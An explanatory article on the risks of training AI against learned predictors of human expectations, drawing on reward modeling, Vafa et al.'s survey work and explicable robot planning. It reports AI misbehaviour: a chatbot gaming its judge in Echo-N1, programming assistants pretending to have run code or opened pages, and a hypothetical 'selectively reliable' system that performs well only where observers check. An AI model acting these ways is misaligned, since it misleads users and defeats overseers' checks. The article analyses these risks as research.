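# Risks of training AI to be predictable to a learned model of human expectations

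## What it means to train an AI against a model of human expectations

Training an AI to be predictable means adjusting it until its behavior matches what people expect of it. Asking people about every action would take too long, so developers can train a second model on a sample of human judgments to predict what people expect. This model then scores the first AI automatically, giving it a higher reward the more closely its behavior matches those predictions. The training is meant to produce a system that people can anticipate and check, but it could produce one that is dependable only on the tasks people happen to look at.

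### The training procedure

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries something, a program returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the AI to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Researchers call the AI in training the *policy* because, mathematically, it is a rule that turns each situation into an action or, for a chatbot, each prompt into an answer.

The reward in chess is easy to define because a game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, but nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning a reward function, called a *reward model*, from users' feedback and then training the policy to maximize it. Chatbot developers apply this idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, people see two answers and pick the better one,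 because their absolute ratings are inconsistent. A language model learns to predict these choices, and its scores serve as the policy's reward.

Such a score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and a policy can raise the proxy without achieving what they want. In *Echo-N1* (2025), for example, the developers wanted a chatbot that talked more like a person, so they had another language model judge whether each sentence came from a human or a machine. The reward kept rising while the chatbot's sentences grew strange. The policy had learned to produce text that the judge mistook for human writing, and the developers decided they needed to train their own judge.

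Training against human expectations follows the same pattern, with a different question put to people:

1. Collect forecasts. People look at a task or a situation and state what they think the AI will do, or how likely it is to succeed.
2. Fit an *expectation predictor*. A model learns from these forecasts to estimate what people would expect in cases nobody asked them about.
3. Reward agreement. The policy acts, a program compares the action or its result with the predictor's estimate, and the reward rises with the match.

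Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) carried out the first two steps for language models in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They studied how people infer from one answer where else a model will succeed, which they call the human generalization function, and fitted a predictor to it. They used the predictor to evaluate models and did not train any model on it.

All three steps appear together in work on simulated navigation and driving. In 2022 Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search*, proposed showing people pairs of short behavior clips and asking which clip was more expected. From the replies they fitted a score *u* for each action in each situation. If U₁ and U₂ are the total scores of two clips, the probability that a person calls clip 1 the more expected is

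P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(U₁) / (exp(U₁) + exp(U₂)).

A lead of one point thus corresponds to a 73% chance, and a lead of two points to 88%. The policy then trains on *r* + λ*u*, where *r* is the designers' own reward for doing the task well and λ sets how much weight expectation gets. When λ is zero, people's expectations have no influence, and as it grows, the task reward matters less. The full objective also contains two terms that favor randomness.

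No published experiment appears to have trained a leading language model on a reward of this kind. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It asks a language model for a rule describing how it handles some class of requests, collects its answer to an actual request of that class, has a judge score whether the answer fits the rule, and uses that score as the reward. The expectation therefore comes from the model's own statement, not from a person's forecast. When Pres and colleagues trained the rules to fit the behavior, a separate auditing model's success at predicting refusals rose from 36% to 92%. When they trained the behavior to fit the rules, the failure rate on HarmBench, a test built from harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%.

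*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes an AI agent that can either conform to people's mental model of it or change that model by explaining itself. Training against an expectation predictor only makes the AI conform. The AI has to match whatever people believed about it when they made their forecasts, even if they were wrong.

### Forecasts and demands

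The training procedure depends on whether the developer takes "expect" to mean forecast, as in "I expect the train to be late," or demand, as in "I expect you to be on time."

What people expect an AI to do and what they want it to do are often the same. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot told to darken a room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. For a robot that moves with difficulty, breaking the bulbs might take the least effort, but a person in the room would neither expect nor want that.

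Some research on expectations concerns only what users want from an AI. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an expectation as something the user hoped to get from an answer. Starting from 4.8 million real conversations, the study used what people wrote after a disappointing reply to identify 34,876 such expectations in 12,000 selected exchanges. The best of the six models tested, GPT-4o, scored an average of 2.72 out of 5 for meeting them. This score is evidence of how well chatbots satisfy people, but it has little bearing on whether people could have said beforehand what the chatbot would do.

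The gap between the senses matters most where people have low expectations of an AI. Suppose *b* is the probability people give to a right answer, and the policy earns *b* when it is right and 1 − *b* when it is wrong. Vafa and colleagues use this score for evaluation when they weigh both kinds of error equally, and it is a sensible measure of how well people's beliefs fit a model. Used as a reward, however, it can favor wrong answers. On a task where people give the AI a 20% chance of being right, a right answer earns 0.2 and a wrong answer earns 0.8. A separate bonus for correctness fixes this if it is above 0.6 in this example, or above 1 to cover every possible forecast. The designers therefore have to add the demand for correctness separately, much as Gong and Zhang do with their task reward *r*.

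A person's forecast of an AI's behavior also depends on their beliefs about the world. In Gong and Zhang's derivation, the learned score *u* is the sum of two parts, one reflecting how the person thinks the AI will choose to act and the other how they think the surroundings will respond. Their example is a drone flying to a destination in a heavy wind that the observer does not know about. The observer expects a nearly straight flight, which the wind makes impossible. A smooth curve would be more efficient, but a zigzag looks more like the expected straight line and so scores higher on expectation. The observer wants nothing unreasonable, but their ignorance of the wind affects the reward.

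An AI can meet human expectations, in either sense of the word, without acting like a human. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) distinguishes the behavior people prefer in a model from the behavior people themselves produce, and derives that training on preferences narrows the range of human behavior a model covers. People can also expect an AI to answer quite differently from a person, and an accurate predictor of their expectations would then reward that answer.

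### What a person can predict

A forecast about an AI may concern what it will do, whether it will succeed, or whether anyone will be able to check the result. These are separate questions, even in simple cases. Nearly everyone can predict that a calculator will get a long multiplication right, though few can predict the digits it will show. A mathematician might be confident that a program will produce a correct proof and equally confident that no colleague will be able to follow it.

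*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that the useful forecasts are often those of success or safety, since people frequently use AI to get results they could not have produced or foreseen. A client who asks for a marketing speech may want to be surprised by the wording, but needs to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offense and persuade its audience.

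The same work illustrates predictable success with six imaginary self-driving systems. All six have the same average performance, 62.5%, so a passenger could not choose between them on the average alone. One system's results depend on how winding the road is, so a passenger who looks at the map can judge whether to take the car. Another's depend on fog. Two others succeed and fail in patterns too complex for a simple rule to capture, if they have a pattern at all.

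Whether people can check an output depends on both the output and the checker. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) defines *checkability* as requiring that the checker accept the correct solutions a helpful AI offers and reject every incorrect solution, including those a comparable AI has designed to deceive it. Checkability is a much stronger property than predictability, because an answer can look exactly as people expected and still contain an error that none of them notices.

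### Predictability and legibility

Robotics researchers encountered a version of this problem when studying how robot arms move. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) observed that their field tended to equate making a robot's intentions clear with making it move as expected. They argue that the two properties are fundamentally different and often contradict each other.

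If an arm is reaching for the left of two cups that stand close together, an observer who already knows the goal expects a straight reach. *Predictability* in this setting is P(path given goal), the probability of the motion once the goal is known. An observer who doesn't know the goal has to infer it from the motion, and *legibility* is P(goal given path). A straight reach makes this inference hard because straight reaches to neighboring cups begin almost identically. An exaggerated curve out to the left reveals the goal early.

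In an invented example of this conflict, the opening of a straight reach has probability 0.60 if the goal is the left cup and 0.50 if it is the right cup, while the opening of a wide leftward curve has probabilities 0.10 and 0.01. If both cups are equally likely at the outset, an observer who sees the straight start will be only 55% sure that the goal is the left cup (0.60 divided by 1.10). The curve is far more informative, making the observer 91% sure (0.10 divided by 0.11), but it is six times less expected than the straight reach when the goal is the left cup.

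Exaggerating a robot's motion makes it more legible only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a robot could depart from the expected path and tested the results on novice users. Legibility rose significantly within the limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and users were less confident that they knew what the robot intended. Some predictability therefore seems necessary for legibility, but an arm rewarded only for following the expected path would learn to reach straight and lose the early signal of its goal.

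"Legible" has a slightly different meaning for written answers. Kirchner and colleagues call an output legible when people can understand it well enough to spot any errors, and they note that roboticists apply the term to intent. Both uses concern what an observer can work out from what the AI produces. A predictor that has learned only what people foresee would not necessarily reward legibility in either sense.

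### A system that is dependable where people look

Suppose an AI faces 1,000 tasks and observers check 800 of them. System A is right on 90% of all tasks. System B is right on 99% of the checked tasks and 40% of the others.

| | 800 checked tasks | 200 unchecked tasks | All 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 720 right | 180 right | 900 right |
| System B | 792 right | 80 right | 872 right |

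People base their forecasts on answers they have seen checked, and developers can score whether a system succeeded as expected only where somebody knows the right answer. Both the predictor and the reward therefore depend on the 800 checked tasks. If people expect right answers on those tasks, B meets the expectation 792 times and A only 720 times. Training against a predictor fitted to those tasks favors B, even though B gets 28 fewer tasks right overall. B has *selective reliability*, meaning that it is more dependable on the cases observers check than on the rest.

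The loss falls on anyone who assumes that B's record on the checked tasks extends to the unchecked ones. That person expects about 198 right answers out of 200 and gets 80. The same assumption about A leads them to expect 180, which is what they get. However, an observer who knew exactly where B's reliability stopped could predict B slightly better than A. Forecasting "right" for the checked tasks and "wrong" for the others would be correct 912 times out of 1,000, while the best such forecast for A, "right" every time, is correct 900 times. The harm arises because people do not know where B's reliability stops, and they cannot learn this from feedback on the checked tasks alone.

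Checking more tasks would help, up to a point. With these percentages, B, which scores 99% on checked tasks, gets more right answers in total than A once at least 848 tasks are checked. Whether training would ever produce a system like B is an empirical question. For that to happen, the checked tasks would have to differ from the rest in a way that affects what the policy learns, such as by being shorter or more familiar.

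These distinctions lead to three views of such training. The first is that an AI that fits people's guesses about where it will succeed may serve them better than a more capable one that does not, because people already rely on those guesses to choose where to use an AI. Work by Vafa and colleagues supports this view. The opposing view is that a reward based on human judgment favors whatever satisfies the judge, so training may favor telling users what they already believe over being honest, as *What Values May an AI Learn?* argues. The third view, which Kirchner and colleagues put into practice, is that a learned checker can be a useful guide provided that developers also train it against deliberate attempts to fool it.

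## The case for matching expectations: people choose where to rely on an AI

A standard benchmark gives every AI the same questions and counts the right answers, but in everyday use people decide which questions to ask. A business owner may let a chatbot summarize her meeting notes but answer client emails herself, because she thinks it does the first job well and the second badly. If she has misjudged it, she can get poor results even from a chatbot with an excellent benchmark score. Vafa and colleagues therefore argue that the best language model is the one that lets people infer most reliably where it will succeed.

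### How a more capable model can do worse

A benchmark fixes in advance how much each question *x* counts. Vafa and colleagues instead weight questions by how often people choose to ask them. Let *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) equal 1 if the model *f* answers *x* correctly and 0 if it does not, and let *h*(*x*|*f*) be the share of question *x* among all those that people give to *f*. The model's *human-deployed performance* is then

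Σₓ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)).

This score rises if the model answers more questions correctly, and also if people bring it more of the questions it can already answer.

Their main example compares two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model 1 can do nothing else. Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. On any fixed list of questions, Model 2 does at least as well as Model 1. However, a user who realizes that Model 1 knows only arithmetic will use it only for arithmetic and never get a wrong answer. The same user might conclude that Model 2 can do all mathematics, rely on it for single-variable calculus, and get wrong answers.

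Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. Model 1's user asks 100 questions and gets 100 right answers, while Model 2's user asks 300 and gets 200. Model 1 has the higher human-deployed performance, 100% against 67%, even though Model 2 gives twice as many right answers. Which user is better off depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points, Model 1 scores 100 and Model 2 scores 200 − 100*c*. Model 1, the less capable model, is more useful only if *c* is above 1, meaning that a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good. This is plausible for medical advice but less so for birthday party ideas.

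Vafa and colleagues also prove that such reversals are possible for almost any pair of models. Suppose the stronger model gets right everything the weaker one does but still makes at least one mistake, and the weaker model gets at least one question right. If people give the stronger model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, the weaker model scores 1 and the stronger scores 0. The proof places no limit on how badly people choose, so it does not show that reversals are common. How often they occur depends on how people judge what a model can do.

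### What people infer from a single answer

Nobody can try a model on every question, so people try a few and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa and colleagues describe these guesses with a human generalization function, *b*(*x*|*x′*, *f*), which is the probability a person assigns to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to another question, *x′*.

They measured it with an online survey covering 79 tasks from MMLU, a collection of test questions on academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks chosen to be difficult for language models. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

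For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of a model's arithmetic. To find more informative pairs, the researchers used a bandit method, which concentrates on options that have worked well so far while continuing to try others. After each of seven rounds, they trained a model on the replies and drew most of the next round's pairs from the 10% of pairs it rated most likely to change people's minds. The resulting dataset contains 18,972 examples, including a test set of 492 that each combine the judgments of at least eight people.

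Vafa and colleagues then compared several ways of predicting whether a person would revise their belief. They scored each by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pair of questions that changed a person's belief above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The simplest baseline used only whether the model had answered the first question correctly, and scored 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. BERT, a small language model from 2018 that the researchers fine-tuned on the survey, scored 0.81 using the text of both questions.

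This result matters for training because it means people's expectations have enough structure for a machine to learn. GPT-4 scored only 0.64, but the comparison is uneven because BERT was trained on 18,480 examples and GPT-4 was given only ten in its prompt. BERT's performance also varied by subject. Its AUC on sports questions was 0.20, much worse than guessing, although some task scores come from as few as five test examples. A policy trained against such a predictor could learn to exploit its weak spots, even if the predictor does well on average.

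People's inferences often fail because language models have unusual combinations of strengths and weaknesses. In one case from the survey, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions soccer players held as they swapped places, and respondents became more confident that it would answer a very similar question correctly, but it got that question wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a related failure called "potemkin understanding," in which a model can define a concept such as metaphor but cannot reliably recognize examples of it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not, so such gaps mislead them.

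The same inferences seem to be more accurate about people than about language models. In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues had respondents predict how humans and language models would answer high school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. When respondents were confident an answer would be right, human answers were right more often than model answers. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes similar evidence from Dreyfuss and Raux, whose subjects used what is difficult for people to judge what would be difficult for a language model.

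### Which models fit people's expectations

Vafa and colleagues tested how well eight language models matched people's expectations, using BERT in place of human respondents. They used the score described earlier, *b* for a right answer and 1 − *b* for a wrong one, but multiplied the score for wrong answers by α to set how much those answers count. They then divided the total by the highest possible total for the same answers, so a perfect match scores 1.

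The value of α corresponds to how cautious a user is. Someone for whom a mistake costs α times what a right answer is worth should rely on the AI only when their belief in it reaches α/(1 + α). If α is 1, this threshold is 50%, and if α is 99, it is 99%. The scores of five of the models were:

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
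| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50% threshold and last at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. People see a capable model answer more questions correctly, so they expect more of it on other questions, including those it will get wrong.

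The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it makes GPT-4 the worst choice is weak. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, so the score is close to people's average doubt that the model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. That doubt was about 39% for Alpaca and 38% for GPT-4, so people were substantially overconfident in both models, by almost the same amount. GPT-4 had the highest score at the 90% threshold, and at 99% all eight models scored within 0.013 of each other.

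A gap of that size could be due to chance. The researchers used 500 sampled pairs of questions and gave no margins of error. If GPT-4 missed 150 of the questions, and people's doubt about those had a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the average would be about 0.012. The beliefs are also approximate, because BERT predicts only whether a belief will change, and the researchers filled in the new belief from survey averages. Cross-entropy, another scoring rule that penalizes confident errors more heavily, also ranked GPT-4 last at 99%, but first at 95%.

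All eight models are now old, and apparently no one has published a direct replication with current ones. The 2024 results don't show whether newer models make fewer of the errors that surprise people, or whether people now trust them so much that the remaining errors do more damage.

### The model that always fails

A model that answers every question wrong can get a perfect score on this measure. If people expect it to fail every time, *b* is always 0 and the model receives α on each question, the most it could have received, so its final score is 1. A model that answers every question correctly scores only 0.7 if people give it a 70% chance of being right each time. A developer who used the measure as a reward would therefore also need the correctness bonus described earlier.

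Human-deployed performance does not have this flaw, since a useless model scores 0 on any question people give it. But it averages over the questions people choose, so a model that everyone uses only to add single digits could score 100%. Counting points as in the calculus example, with *c* subtracted for each mistake, avoids both problems. The useless model earns nothing if nobody relies on it, and the model used only to add single digits earns little because it does little.

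*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that "a model that always fails is fully predictable." It defines a system's unpredictability as the smallest error that any predictor of a given type and budget can achieve when forecasting the system's success, which is zero whether the system always succeeds or always fails. Developers should therefore look for the best available combinations of predictability and performance, and may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. In one competition between AI agents on navigation tasks, the entrant Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much harder to predict. Someone deciding which tasks to hand over might reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

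The work also proposes finding a system's *validity envelope*, the largest set of conditions in which the system performs well enough and a predictor can forecast its performance accurately enough. A delivery robot that fails on icy roads can still be useful if its operators know not to send it out when the roads are icy.

A model can also predict when an AI will fail. In an experiment that the work describes, researchers trained a small model to forecast when versions of GPT-3 would fail at tidying up data, and discarded the tasks to which it gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures but also lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Without any change to GPT-3, accuracy rose from 55.2% on all tasks to 69.2% on those that remained. Where such a forecaster is available, telling people when to trust an AI may be an alternative to training it to fit what they already believe.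 Vafa and colleagues likewise suggest interfaces that help people understand where a model performs well.

### Errors that people can learn

People also learn from experience, and some patterns of error are easier to learn than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy*, using a game in which players inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players could accept Marvin's verdict, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button to get the correct answer and earn nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only when Marvin had a better than 80% chance of being right. The players could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

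The researchers call the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its *error boundary*. They varied how simple Marvin's boundary was and how strictly its errors followed it. Players earned more when one description, such as "red and square," covered all of Marvin's errors than when two were needed. They earned less when each object had more features. When Marvin sometimes erred outside the described group as well as inside it, only about half the players chose correctly, and they barely improved with practice.

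Bansal and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate AIs can lead to different results for their users, and that a slightly less accurate AI is sometimes the better choice. The study was small, with 25 workers in each condition. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, so the results may overstate how well a typical user would learn.

The experiment supports training AIs to fail in simple patterns, but people need not expect those patterns beforehand. Nobody would guess that Marvin fails on small circles, though one worker had largely worked it out after about 45 rounds. An expectation predictor fitted to first impressions would score Marvin poorly for an error that people could soon learn to avoid.

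More recent evidence also suggests that people tolerate unexpected patterns. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Each person saw one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. People who saw one error bid 27 cents on average, and those who saw five bid 21 cents. The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones, because they are more surprising. People who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who saw errors on hard diagrams bid 25 cents, but the difference was not statistically significant.

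Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reliance on an AI depends partly on whether its abilities match their prior expectations and partly on how clearly they can see where those abilities end. Both patterns of error in their experiment were easy to see. If people can get used to any pattern that is clear enough, the result weakens the argument for matching expectations. But the researchers compared average bids, which measure how willing people were to use the tool, not whether they picked the right diagrams for it. The experiment could also have missed a difference smaller than about 5 cents.

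Deciding where to rely on a real chatbot is harder because the same system does many kinds of work. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each. People carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Those who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, requires. These beliefs were the main influence on whether they accepted the AI's output.

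The findings of Biswas and colleagues strengthen the case for adapting the AI. If people learn slowly and apply lessons from one task to others where those lessons don't hold, waiting for them to discover an AI's weaknesses could be harmful. The findings also give more reason to think that an expectation predictor would learn people's mistaken beliefs.

### From measuring the match to training for it

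Planners that account for what observers expect are well established in robotics, but for language models there are mostly proposals. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers optimize for simple and consistent error patterns, either by including them in the loss function (the formula that training tries to minimize) or by adding them as a constraint on it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes two ideas from a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues: penalizing errors on easy tasks more heavily than errors on hard ones, and using human expectations to teach models to decline questions beyond their ability.

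The first idea responds to a mismatch between how well language models perform and how difficult people think a task is. José Hernández Orallo, one of the researchers, describes this mismatch in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. The study found that models tend to do worse on tasks that people consider harder, but this trend is little help to a user if some errors still turn up on tasks that look easy.

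Penalizing errors more heavily on tasks that people judge easy has an advantage over rewarding agreement with forecasts: it still penalizes every error, so a model that always fails gets the worst possible result. People's judgments affect only which errors the developers try hardest to remove. However, the remaining errors would tend to fall on hard tasks, where users may be least able to notice them.

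Developers might also train an AI to meet expectations in the sense of demands. This would require working out what users want, which models are not yet good at. Li and colleagues gave six models the opening requests from real conversations and asked them to predict what each user would turn out to expect. Users expressed 2.91 expectations on average, and even with ten guesses, the best model covered only about 40% of them.

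That figure probably understates the models' knowledge of user expectations. The expectations come from users' follow-ups to disappointing replies, so the sample favors those an earlier chatbot had missed. The models were also small or dated. Still, training on the expectations raised the satisfaction score of Llama-3.1 8B only from 2.17 to 2.21 out of 5 and left that of Mistral 7B at 2.39. Giving the unchanged models a learned signal of what the user probably wanted worked slightly better, with scores of 2.37 and 2.50. Li and colleagues think expectations vary too much between users and situations to work well as a direct training target.

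Some expectations are also impossible to meet. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves et al., 2025) screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming and found 450 in which the user assumed that the assistant had an ability it lacked, such as opening a web page or running code. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations and sometimes pretended to have done what the user asked. Among the most common misconceptions, it refused least often when the task was easiest to fake. The assistant used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without tools. Many later products can browse the web and run code, but the problem remains wherever users overestimate an AI. Someone who asks for a summary of a linked page expects a summary, and an assistant that cannot open the link can meet that expectation only by making one up. Rewarding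 an AI for doing what people expect would discourage the honest reply unless the developers rewarded honesty separately.

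## Machines that plan to do what people expect

For more than a decade, robotics researchers have built machines that consider people's expectations when planning. Their approach, *explicable planning*, is the most literal use of a learned model of expectations as an objective. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. An explicable planner also estimates how closely each sequence matches what an observer would expect the robot to do, and it will choose a less efficient sequence for a closer match.

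### The robot's model and the human's model

An explicable planner needs two models of the robot. The robot's own model lists the actions it can take, with each action's preconditions, effects and cost. The human's model has the same form but contains what the person believes about those actions, right or wrong. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, precise moves. The car's sensors and steering may make this the best maneuver, but a passenger who assumes that it drives like a person will find it reckless.

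*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) uses this mismatch to define inexplicable plans. The robot's best plan is inexplicable if, by the costs in the person's model, it is worse than the plan they would have chosen for the robot.

Zhang and colleagues have the planner choose the plan π that minimizes

cost(π) + α × dist(π, π′),

where π′ is the plan the person expects, dist measures how different the two plans are, and α sets how much that difference matters.

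Suppose an office robot has to deliver a laptop and a cup of coffee, and people expect it to make two trips. Two trips cost 16 and have a distance of 0 from the expected plan. Carrying both on one tray costs only 10 but has a distance of 0.8. Putting a lid on the cup first costs 12 in total and has a distance of 0.4. The planner picks the lowest total in each row:

| Weight α | One tray | One tray, lid on cup | Two trips |
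|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **11.6** | 12.8 | 16 |
| 8 | 16.4 | **15.2** | 16 |
| 15 | 22 | 18 | **16** |

The robot's plan changes when α passes 5 and again at 10. Between those values, its plan is to use the lid, which is neither the most efficient option nor the one people expected.

The robot may be unable to carry out the expected plan, or the plan may be extremely inefficient for it, so the planner cannot simply copy that plan. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore use the human's model to guide the search and the robot's own model to determine what is possible.

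A robot can match people's expectations and still be hard to predict. Sreedharan and colleagues count a plan as explicable if it is close to any plan the person considers reasonable. They count it as more predictable the fewer ways the person sees to finish the task after the robot's first few steps. If three routes to a door look equally sensible, taking any of them is explicable, but an onlooker has only a one-in-three chance of guessing the route beforehand.

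### Learning which actions make sense to people

The main difficulty is finding out what people expect, because nobody can inspect a person's model directly. Zhang and colleagues asked people which task the robot seemed to be working on during each action. A plan's score is the share of its actions that people can connect with a task, and the remaining actions count as inexplicable.

In one example, a rover has to fill a storage area and observe two locations. An observer labels its first moves "collect." When the rover then heads away from the storage area, the observer is surprised but supposes it is going to observe something. When the rover turns back to where it has just been, the observer can't think of a purpose and leaves the label blank.

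The researchers used labels like these to train a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each item in a sequence while taking its neighbors into account. A planner can use the predicted labels to choose among finished plans or to guide its search for a new one.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks looked just like the others but were heavier and took the robot more effort to lift. Thirteen people watched recordings of two plans for each of eight towers. One plan was chosen only to minimize effort, and the other was also chosen to be explicable. The viewers found a purpose for 97% of the actions in the explicable plans and 78% of those in the least-effort plans. They rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the least-effort plans 6.92.

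These differences are large, but the researchers chose towers for which the plan that took the least effort was likely to look odd, so the study does not show how often a robot would need the method. For one tower, meeting expectations meant working harder to fit a false belief. The easiest plan was to leave a heavy block in place and stack two light ones on top of it. The explicable plan moved the heavy block, which took fewer actions and so looked more sensible to anyone who thought all the blocks weighed the same.

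Zakershahrak and Zhang (2019), in *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, applied the labeling method to a simulated disaster search in which a person directs the robot. To collect training data, they asked people after every robot action whether it made sense. On four test maps, the share of explicable actions was 82.0% for their planner, 67.2% for a planner that considered only cost, and 81.1% for plans made with people in control. The two planners' scores differed on only two of the maps. Zakershahrak and Zhang leave open whether such plans improve teamwork.

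People's expectations also change as they watch. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) therefore scores each action against what the person would expect after seeing the previous ones, then averages these scores over the plan.

### Learning how people judge departures from the expected plan

Kulkarni and colleagues wrote out the human's model and used learning only to find out how people judge departures from it. To build the model for a simulated self-driving car, they asked 20 licensed drivers eight questions about how such a car should behave. All 20 said, for example, that it should signal before changing lanes. The researchers used the majority answers and left out two questions on which the drivers were divided.

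An ordinary planner could then use this model to generate the plans a driver would expect. The researchers compared each candidate plan with the closest of these, using three measures:

- **Action distance** is the share of actions that appear in only one of the two plans. If A and B are the sets of actions, it equals 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.
- **Causal link distance** makes the same comparison for links between actions, where one action creates a condition that the next one needs.
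- **State sequence distance** compares, step by step, which facts are true as each plan unfolds.

One measure would not be enough, because a plan can contain the right actions in the wrong order. A car that signals after changing lanes takes the same actions as one that signals before, so the action distance between them is zero. But their state sequences differ, because the first car's signal is off while it changes lanes.

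The drivers watched simulated plans and marked each action as explicable or not, which produced 159 scores. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learned to estimate these scores from the three distances. It accounted for 90% of the variation in them, compared with 54% for a linear method. For a robot that delivered drinks, parcels and electronic devices, a random forest trained on 40 examples accounted for 75% of the variation.

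The researchers then had ten people score plans for 13 new driving problems. The explicable plan scored higher than the most efficient one on every problem, though it was less efficient on seven. In the delivery study, nine people scored plans for eight problems and again favored the explicable plans. These were all less efficient because the robot made extra trips to keep drinks away from electronics.

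In both studies, people judged actions they had already seen, so the results are good evidence that the plans made sense to them but weaker evidence that they could have predicted the plans. The scores also do not measure whether an expectation was sound. Although people who wanted the drinks kept away from the electronics had a good reason, and those who expected the robot to lift the heavy block did not know its weight, an explicable planner treats both expectations the same way.

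The planner also optimizes its plans against the learned score. Adding an action can raise the score or lower it, as when a car parks correctly and then switches on its turn signal, so the planner cannot stop at the first good plan. It keeps searching for plans with higher predicted scores until it has tried everything within a cost limit. That limit and the small number of possible actions leave few opportunities to exploit errors in the score.

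### Explaining the better plan instead

Instead of changing its plan, a robot can keep the better one and correct the person's beliefs. It looks for the smallest set of facts that would make its plan the best one in the person's updated model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combined this strategy with explicable planning. Their planner minimizes

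(number of facts explained) + k × (extra plan cost),

where the extra cost is the amount by which the chosen plan exceeds the robot's cheapest one. A high k leads the robot to explain more, and a low k leads it to conform more.

In a demonstration of the planner, a robot works in a damaged building, directed by a commander outside who has an old map. Rubble blocks the route the commander expects. The route that takes the least work runs through a gap where a wall has collapsed, but to justify it the robot must report three changes to the map. The robot could instead clear the rubble from another corridor, which takes more work but requires it to report only that the expected route is blocked.

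In a game based on this situation, 27 people judged whether the robot's routes were the best available, and could give up points to see an explanation. The plans had these average costs:

| Plan | Cost to the robot | Facts explained |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 8.5 | 1 |
| Fully explicable | 16 | 0 |

Full conformity nearly tripled the cost of the robot's plan. Based on these averages, the planner would conform fully only if k were below about 0.13, and would choose the lowest-cost plan with a full explanation once k exceeded 0.5. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from different sets of maps and include only 25 balanced plans and 40 explicable ones.

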